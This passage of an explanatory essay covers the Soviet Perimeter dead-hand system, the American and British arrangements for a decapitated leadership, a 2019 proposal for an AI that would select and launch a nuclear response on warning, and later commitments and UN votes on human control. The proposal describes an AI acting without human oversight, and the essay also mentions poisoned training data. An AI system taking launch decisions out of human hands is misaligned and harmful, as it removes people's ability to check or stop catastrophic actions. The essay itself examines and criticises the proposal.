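Perimeter's conditions could be met without an attack, though the examples are hypothetical. Suppose the leaders have armed the system during a crisis, and an accident or terrorist attack sets off a nuclear weapon near Moscow. The explosion destroys the cables and aerials that connect the General Staff to the bunker. The sensors correctly detect the explosion and the link is dead, so launch authority passes to the crew even though no country has attacked.

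Perimeter had several kinds of sensor, which protected it against some mistakes. An earthquake produces shock without the radiation of a nuclear explosion, and a reactor accident releases radiation without a comparable shock. But a single nuclear explosion would affect all the sensors. Their agreement would be good evidence that a nuclear weapon had gone off, though it would not show who had set it off or why.

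Whether the dead link further confirms an attack depends on where the explosion happened. Suppose an officer considers an attack and an accident equally likely before he checks the link, and that in a real attack on the leadership the link fails nine times out of ten. If an accident has no effect on the link, it fails only through an unrelated fault, say one time in 1,000. A dead link is then 900 times as likely in an attack as in an accident, and an officer who finds the link dead can be 99.9 per cent sure of an attack.

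If the accident happens near Moscow and cuts the link half the time, the comparison is between 0.9 and 0.5, so the factor drops from 900 to 1.8 and the officer can be only 64 per cent sure. If he treats the explosion and the dead link as independent signs, he will feel almost certain when he has roughly a one in three chance of being wrong. The mistake would be much less serious for an explosion at a remote missile base, which would be unlikely to cut Moscow's communications.

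A limited strike on the capital would be a real attack, but it may have come from a third country or from an American submarine crew acting without orders. In the published descriptions, neither the sensors nor the checklist identifies the attacker. Perimeter's crew would send the launch order to missiles presumably aimed mostly at the United States, perhaps while the American president was still trying to find someone in Moscow who could accept an explanation.

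Petrov's reasoning would help in both situations. A full American attack would cause hundreds of explosions across the country, so a crew that had recorded only one could wait for others. The risk of waiting is that later warheads could destroy the command rockets or the missiles those rockets are supposed to launch. According to Yarynich, the crew could wait, but it is not publicly known whether their instruments counted explosions or showed where they occurred.

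Dismissing an alarm because it showed only a few missiles could also be a mistake. Perimeter's designers worried about an attack on the leadership, which might well begin with a handful of missiles aimed at Moscow. Petrov was right that five missiles were too few to destroy the Soviet arsenal, but they could have killed most of the people able to order its use.

### Would the crew have launched?

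Hoffman told Daily Kos that the crew was a "human firewall". The National Security Archive is less confident and suggests that Perimeter may have minimised the human safeguards the Americans relied on. Hoffman also reports that Blair was uneasy to find launch orders in the hands of so few people "with so much automation". Andropov seems to have understood the general problem, at least on the American side. According to History News Network, he warned a West German politician in 1983 that the man at the nuclear button could be "a drunken American sergeant or a drug addict".

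Yarynich would not predict even his own behaviour, and nobody tested a crew under real conditions. An exercise could not have shown what a crew would do, because officers who know that the missiles will not fly are not deciding whether to kill millions of people. Training, anger and the belief that their families were dead might have led them to launch. They might also have concluded that a launch would save nobody, with no superior left to order it or punish them for refusing.

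The chance of a launch would have depended heavily on whether the officers had to agree. Suppose there are three officers, each with a 70 per cent chance of being willing to launch, and their choices are independent. The chance of a launch is then 34 per cent if all three must take part and 97 per cent if any one of them can do it alone. Neither Hoffman nor Thompson says which rule applied. The officers' choices would not be independent in practice, since they would be talking to each other in a small room and the senior man's opinion would probably carry the most weight.

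Petrov's situation was easier in several ways than the one a Perimeter crew would have faced, though he is the obvious example for anyone who wants to trust such a crew. His job was to report an attack, and he had no power to launch anything. If he was wrong, radar could still reveal the mistake before the warheads arrived. He could telephone other people, and no bomb had gone off. The crew of an armed Perimeter would have had real explosions on their instruments and nobody to call, and they could not have reversed a decision to launch.

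One officer is also a very small sample. Even if officers judged false alarms correctly only one time in 20, there would be a 5 per cent chance that a single officer got it right. Five alarms ended without a launch, in November 1979, on 3 and 6 June 1980, in September 1983 and in January 1995. By the same standard, that record is compatible with a success rate as low as 55 per cent. Even this overstates the evidence for officers' judgement, because several people and sensors contributed to each result. The record is also biased towards successes, because nobody would have been left to write about a false alarm that led to a nuclear war.

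### Trusting the instruments

Horowitz and colleagues warn that poorly designed automation can make a warning system harder for its users to understand and may lead to automation bias. Systems that follow fixed rules also tend to do badly in situations their designers did not foresee. Perimeter, as Yarynich described it, followed a short list of such rules. If there were a lone explosion in Moscow, a person would need to notice what those rules left out.

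The false alarms provide some evidence that people can resist automation bias. In 1980, American commanders saw a warning of 200 incoming missiles but still checked other sensors. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told President Carter that another malfunction might cause a false alert, but that the people reading the data would prevent any irreversible action. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, thought this too optimistic. If the Soviets had been testing missiles at the time, or if relations had been worse, the same people might have reacted differently.

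More recent evidence on how readily people trust automated weapons is mixed. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 were a case of automation bias, whereas the British citizens in Schwartz and Horowitz's surveys were wary of automated launches. But those citizens were answering survey questions, with time to consider how the machine might fail. They might be less sceptical if they were sitting in front of it with a few minutes to act.

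In the American alarms, commanders could check NORAD's computers against satellites and radars. Petrov had no second sensor in the first few minutes, but he knew the satellites' weaknesses and had a clear idea of how a real attack should look. A bunker crew might have had neither advantage. If they trained mainly on simulated attacks in which the correct response was to launch, they would have learned to work through the checklist quickly and had little practice in doubting it.

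The commanders who chose the crew also had to decide how sceptical an officer they wanted. An officer as sceptical as Petrov would be less likely to launch after an accident but more likely to hesitate after a real attack, making retaliation less certain. The Soviet military did not obviously reward such scepticism. Petrov said that his superiors first praised him and promised him a reward, then reprimanded him for failing to keep the duty log during the alarm. He never received the reward, and he believed this was because honouring him would have meant punishing the people responsible for the satellites.

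## What other nuclear states chose

American and British leaders could also be killed before they ordered retaliation, and their forces needed an authorised order to launch. Both governments relied on officers to recognise that the leadership was gone, whereas Perimeter relied mostly on sensors and a check on communication links.

### American command rockets and aircraft

The United States had command rockets about twenty years before Perimeter went on duty. Its Emergency Rocket Communications System began in 1963 with small rockets in Nebraska. In 1967 the Air Force moved the system to Minuteman missiles in Missouri, where it stayed until 1991. Officers could load a recorded message of up to 90 seconds into a missile's transmitter and launch the missile, which then repeated the message to bombers, command aircraft and missile crews within radio range.

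American missile crews who heard a command rocket's message still had to check its codes and turn their own keys, unlike the Soviet silo crews in Blair's account. A command rocket launched by mistake would therefore have reached people who could question the order, though they were trained to obey a valid one.

The Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, also kept a general and his staff in the air around the clock from February 1961 to July 1990. This operation, Looking Glass, duplicated the command's underground headquarters. From 1967, officers on board could launch Minuteman missiles by radio. Other aircraft relayed orders to submarines. Another was kept ready for the president, though it might take off without him, as it did during the false alarm of 1979.

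One part of the American system worked somewhat like Perimeter's communications check. According to published descriptions of the Minuteman, signals from the underground launch centres normally stopped a silo from accepting commands from launch-control aircraft. If those signals ceased for long enough, the silo began accepting the aircraft's commands. Losing the link therefore changed which crew could launch the missile, but that crew still needed permission from the president or a successor, or under instructions issued earlier.

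### Orders given in advance

In 1957 President Eisenhower approved instructions that let senior commanders use nuclear weapons if the country or its forces came under attack and there was no time, or no way, to consult the president. The commanders received detailed versions in 1959. President Kennedy kept the arrangement, even though his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned him in January 1961 that a commander who faced a large Soviet attack and could not reach the president might start a nuclear war on his own initiative.

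Until October 1968, the instructions called for a full nuclear attack on both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing during an attack on the United States, according to documents that the National Security Archive published in 2012. This applied even if only one of the two countries had attacked, and even if it had used conventional weapons. President Johnson then approved changes that allowed a response against one country alone and ruled out a nuclear reply to a conventional attack. The earlier instructions involved no machine, but they left commanders little discretion.

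The public had no documentary proof of predelegation until 1998. Later presidents have not published their own rules, so the public does not know how much of this authority still exists.

### Sensors without a trigger

The Americans also had sensors that could detect a nuclear attack. In the 1960s, a network called the Bomb Alarm System monitored about a hundred bases and cities for the flash of a nuclear explosion and sent reports to displays in the command posts. Satellites later replaced it. Since the sensors and the command rockets were both in service, American engineers could in principle have built the circuit that Surikov designed for the Soviet General Staff. Danilevich believed that the Americans had once had an automatic system, but there is no good evidence that they did.

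Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, attribute American restraint to the consequences of a failure, which made leaders reluctant to let a machine assess an attack or decide on a launch. That is probably part of the reason, but the Soviet generals had the same worry and still automated more. The Americans also had less to gain from a circuit that detected explosions and launched the command rocket, because they already had a general in the air who could do both and could also notice that an explosion was an accident. Keeping aircraft in the air for 29 years was expensive, but the United States could afford it.

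### A letter in a submarine

Britain's arrangement uses hardly any machinery. A new prime minister writes a letter by hand to the commander of each of the country's four missile submarines, at least one of which has been at sea at all times since 1969. Each letter stays sealed in a safe on board, and the commander opens it only if he concludes that an attack has destroyed the government and that the prime minister and a chosen deputy are dead. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unread.

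The commander is said to receive one of four instructions: to retaliate, not to retaliate, to use his own judgement, or to put himself under an ally's command. He first makes a series of checks, and the historian Peter Hennessy has reported that one is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. As far as is publicly known, the crew needs no code from ashore to fire, but several members must take part.

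The letters do not make retaliation certain, and outsiders cannot know how likely it is. James Callaghan, prime minister in the late 1970s, later said that he would have ordered the use of nuclear weapons if he had thought it necessary, but that he could never have forgiven himself if he had survived. A prime minister who decides against retaliation can say so in the letter and still deter an enemy who has not read it. Secrecy helps the deterrent here because the British government has announced that the letters exist and hides only their contents, whereas Moscow hid the whole of Perimeter.

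| | Perimeter | American predelegation | British letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A bunker crew | Senior commanders, on the ground or in the air | The prime minister in advance, or the submarine's commander if the letter leaves it to him |
| When authority passes | The system is armed, sensors register an explosion and the link to the General Staff is dead | An attack is under way and the commander cannot consult the president in time | The commander concludes that the government has been destroyed |
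| What can stop a launch | Leaders who do not arm it, a working link, or a crew that declines | Contact with the president or a successor, or a commander or crew that declines | Contact with a surviving authority, a letter that forbids it, or a crew that declines |
| What the government made public | Nothing in Soviet times, and a brief confirmation in 2011 | The early rules, decades later | The existence of the letters but not their contents |

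Perimeter can be seen as a form of predelegation in which sensors and a check of communication links determined whether the conditions set in advance had been met. An American commander or a British submarine captain had to judge that for himself. The Soviet system guarded against an officer who wrongly believed, or falsely claimed, that Moscow was gone, but it also lost the judgement of an officer who could see that the instruments had missed something.

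### Geography, trust and submarines

Short warning alone did not drive governments towards automation, or Britain would have automated the most. British Cold War civil defence planning assumed that the public would get about four minutes' warning of a missile attack, less than half of what a Pershing II would have allowed the Soviet Union. But a British prime minister did not need to decide on retaliation in that time, because the submarine at sea would survive and its commander could act days later.

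The submarines therefore seem to be a large part of the explanation. American and British submarines sailed directly into the open Atlantic or Pacific, whereas many Soviet ones had to pass through waters that NATO watched closely. Western estimates usually put about 15 per cent of Soviet missile submarines at sea at any time, compared with more than half of American ones. Most Soviet warheads were on land-based missiles whose positions the Americans knew.

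Submarines protect the missiles, but a government must still decide who may fire them. Messages to a submerged boat are slow and unreliable, so a government that depends on submarines must either build very robust transmitters or trust the crew. Britain trusted its crews, and American crews could also physically launch without a code from outside until the late 1990s, although their orders forbade it.

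The Soviet leadership was much less willing to give officers that ability. Evidence of this distrust, apart from Perimeter itself, includes the years when special units kept warheads apart from their missiles, and Akhromeyev's insistence on absolute control. Separate evidence is needed because it would be circular to infer distrust from Perimeter and then use it to explain Perimeter. Akhromeyev's insistence on control would have made him suspicious of both predelegation to an officer and a circuit that launched without one.

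These causes are hard to separate with so few cases, because the Soviet Union differed from both Western countries in its submarines and in its trust in subordinates. For decades China had a small land-based force, no dependable missile submarines and very centralised control, yet there is no public evidence that it built a system like Perimeter. Chinese planners expected to ride out an attack and reply later with whatever was left. So a vulnerable force and distrust of subordinates may not lead to automation unless the government also wants to send a large reply quickly. However, China is secretive and could have hidden such a system, as the Soviet Union hid Perimeter for years.

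### The 2019 proposal for an American dead hand

In August 2019 Lowther and McGiffin, two American specialists in deterrence, argued in the online magazine War on the Rocks that the United States might need to automate its nuclear response after all. They feared that an attack with hypersonic or stealthy cruise missiles would not leave the president time to take in a warning, choose a response and send the order. Soviet bombers would have needed hours to reach the United States, land-based missiles about 30 minutes and submarine missiles about 15. A hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at five times the speed of sound or more, might arrive six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles might escape detection altogether and destroy the command system first.

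They discussed four options. The United States could build forces able to absorb a first strike, for example by putting missiles on trucks and trains. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was coming. It could also put missiles close to its rivals' borders, so that its rivals had as little time to respond as the Americans and would want to negotiate. They thought each of these three had serious drawbacks. The fourth option was an artificial intelligence system that would detect an attack, then select and direct the response the president had approved beforehand for that kind of attack.

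Lowther and McGiffin stressed that this would go further than Perimeter, because the system would choose the response from its own assessment of the incoming threat. It would also act earlier. Perimeter waits for explosions, but their system was meant to act before the incoming missiles landed, so it would have to launch on warning, with nobody to question the warning. It might have dismissed the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 by comparing several sensors, as the officers did. In Petrov's case, the radar could not yet have shown anything, so the system would have had to either launch on the satellite data alone or wait for radar and lose the time it was supposed to save.

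Field (2019) summed up the proposal in *Strangelove redux* as giving artificial intelligence control over the launch button. Within a month, O'Brien (2019) replied in *Whither Skynet?*, published in War on the Rocks, that an American dead hand should "remain a dead issue".

The most damaging objection is that a fast reply would not save the people under attack, because the attacking missiles would already be in flight when they were detected. Lowther and McGiffin count the deaths of many Americans against absorbing a first strike, but an automatic launch would not prevent those deaths. Speed would help only if the reply destroyed weapons the enemy had held back, or if American forces would otherwise be lost. Most American missile submarines at sea would survive, and Horowitz and colleagues expected states with such secure forces to gain little from automation.

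The new weapons also reduce warning time less than the article implies. At the altitude it gives, five times the speed of sound is roughly 1.5 kilometres a second, so a missile that arrives in six minutes travels about 540 kilometres. The ship or submarine that fired it would have to be within that distance of the American coast, or closer if the target was inland. The Avangard, a Russian glider that the article also lists, travels most of the way on an ordinary long-range missile, and satellites can detect the launch. Poseidon, an underwater drone, is far slower than any missile. A computer cannot respond to stealthy cruise missiles that its sensors have not detected, however fast it works.

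Training such a system would be difficult too, as Lowther and McGiffin admit. A program can learn the game of Go by playing it repeatedly, but nobody can rehearse a nuclear war that way. Mennesson and Harjani, researchers at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, see similar problems with using artificial intelligence anywhere in nuclear command. They warn that there is little real data to learn from, that a system that does well in simulations may fail in use, and that an enemy could corrupt its training data so that it ignores certain threats.

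The proposal's strongest argument is that command is vulnerable. Surviving submarines are useless without an order or a captain with authority to act, and an undetected missile attack could kill the president before he could respond. But predelegation or a letter in a safe addresses this old problem, known as decapitation, without a machine that launches on warning. Lowther and McGiffin also claim that Washington learned of Perimeter and then used its nuclear doctrine to signal that it would not target the Soviet leaders directly. They cite no source, and the claim is hard to reconcile with former officials' statements to Thompson in 2009 that they had never heard of the system.

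Even in 2019, the two men wrote that they were more concerned about the shrinking time for a decision than about the choice of this particular solution. They were still arguing for an American dead hand in 2024, although the American government had by then publicly committed itself to the opposite policy.

### National promises

The Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the Biden administration's main statement of nuclear policy, committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and carrying out a presidential decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Earlier, in the summer, the United States, Britain and France had made a similar joint commitment for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Britain's defence ministry also said in its policy on artificial intelligence that British nuclear weapons would remain under human political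 control at all times.

Congress has been more cautious about writing this into law. In April 2023 a bipartisan group introduced a bill to ban federal spending on any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but it did not pass. The defence act for 2025, which President Biden signed in December 2024, contains a weaker provision. It declares that artificial intelligence should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. This is a statement of policy, and it does not make violations a crime or cut off funding.

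On 16 November 2024 Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first such joint statement by the two countries, and it matters mainly because China had not been part of the Western commitment. It is narrower than that commitment because it concerns only the decision itself, while the Western governments promised human involvement in informing and executing a decision.

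### The vote of 2025

Mexico took the subject to the UN General Assembly the following year. Mexico's delegate explained at the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025) that the draft created no new body and cost nothing. The First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved it by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. *A New World Order Requires Bold Action* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025) lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. On 1 December 2025 the full Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained.

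The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems until nuclear weapons are eliminated. It urges nuclear states to publish policies affirming that command systems containing artificial intelligence "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It also calls for work on common understandings and puts the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026. Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding.

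The United States, Britain and France voted against the resolution, even though it cites their own promises with approval, quoting the American and Chinese statement of 2024 and the policy of Britain and France. In France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered on behalf of all three, they objected that the resolution did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of artificial intelligence, and they repeated their commitment to human control. The resolution does mention benefits for verifying disarmament, but not for running a nuclear force. The Trump administration also objected more broadly to UN involvement. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that it warned of a "global governance regime" when it voted against a separate resolution on military uses of artificial intelligence, which the United States had supported in 2024.

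India and China abstained. At the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), India's delegate said that humans would make any Indian decision to use nuclear weapons, but that artificial intelligence might improve command systems and the technology as a whole should not be stigmatised. According to RSIS, Pakistan abstained because the text overlooked risks outside command systems and differences in how nuclear states manage their forces and what they disclose.

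Russia opposed the resolution as premature, RSIS reports, because the nuclear states had not yet discussed the matter among themselves. The resolution quotes promises of human control by the other four nuclear states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but none by Russia. There is no evidence connecting this with Perimeter. Britain, which has nothing like Perimeter, voted the same way, and Russia's argument about the proper forum is common in arms control.

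By December 2026 the positions had hardly moved. The treaty's review conference ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). In November the Assembly's economic committee approved a Russian draft on governing artificial intelligence by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. The draft left out military uses, according to Коммерсантъ's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), but an economic committee would not normally deal with weapons, so the omission is weak evidence about Russian nuclear policy. In early December states that have joined the separate treaty banning nuclear weapons called for full human control of all such weapons. ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026) reports that there were 75 of them and that all nine nuclear-armed states stayed away from the conference.

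### What "human control" would allow

Russia could accept the American and Chinese wording without changing Perimeter as Yarynich described it. People in the Kremlin arm the system and people in a bunker decide whether to launch, so humans control the decision. Perimeter would meet the wording even if the crew were young, cut off and dependent on the machine for everything they knew about the attack. Even Blair's version, in which a small team only carries out mechanical procedures, might meet it if control requires only that a person perform a physical step in the launch.

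One could also defend the fully automatic Dead Hand, with some effort, by arguing that the leaders would have decided to retaliate when they switched it on, and that the circuit would only have carried out their decision. The same argument applies to Lowther and McGiffin's system, because the president would have approved every response beforehand. But leaders who decide before an attack cannot take account of what the attack turns out to be. Johnson's advisers recognised this problem in 1968 in instructions to human commanders.

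The Western commitment is harder for Perimeter to meet because it covers the actions that inform and execute a decision. Perimeter's sensors and link check inform the crew without an officer taking part, and its command rockets launch missiles without any action by the crews in the silos. Read strictly, the commitment would rule out both. But the Western governments also rely on satellites and computers for warning, and they have not explained how much a person must do for a step to count as having human involvement.

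The General Assembly's resolution demands human control of every nuclear command system, with or without artificial intelligence. Its next paragraph requests that states publish a policy against autonomous decisions, but only for systems that contain artificial intelligence. Mennesson and Harjani use that term for programs that learn from large amounts of data, not those that follow fixed rules. By that definition, Perimeter's sensor logic of the 1980s is not artificial intelligence, so a state could automate a launch with similar circuits and still publish the policy truthfully.

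Switzerland voted for the resolution but complained that it did not address the specific problems of ensuring human control over nuclear weapons. RSIS also notes that nobody has defined control or oversight. A useful definition would require that a person press the button, and also that this person have information that does not come from the machine, have time to use it, and be able to refuse without disobeying an order. A British submarine commander comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, since he can listen to the radio for days before opening the letter. If Yarynich is right, Perimeter's crew had permission to refuse, but they apparently had very little independent information.

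Nobody could easily check compliance with such a definition. Inspectors can count silos and submarines from satellite photographs, but whether a launch needs an officer's approval or a program can trigger it from sensor data depends on wiring, software and standing orders that every nuclear state keeps secret. A government could also keep officers in the launch process but train them never to question what the display shows.
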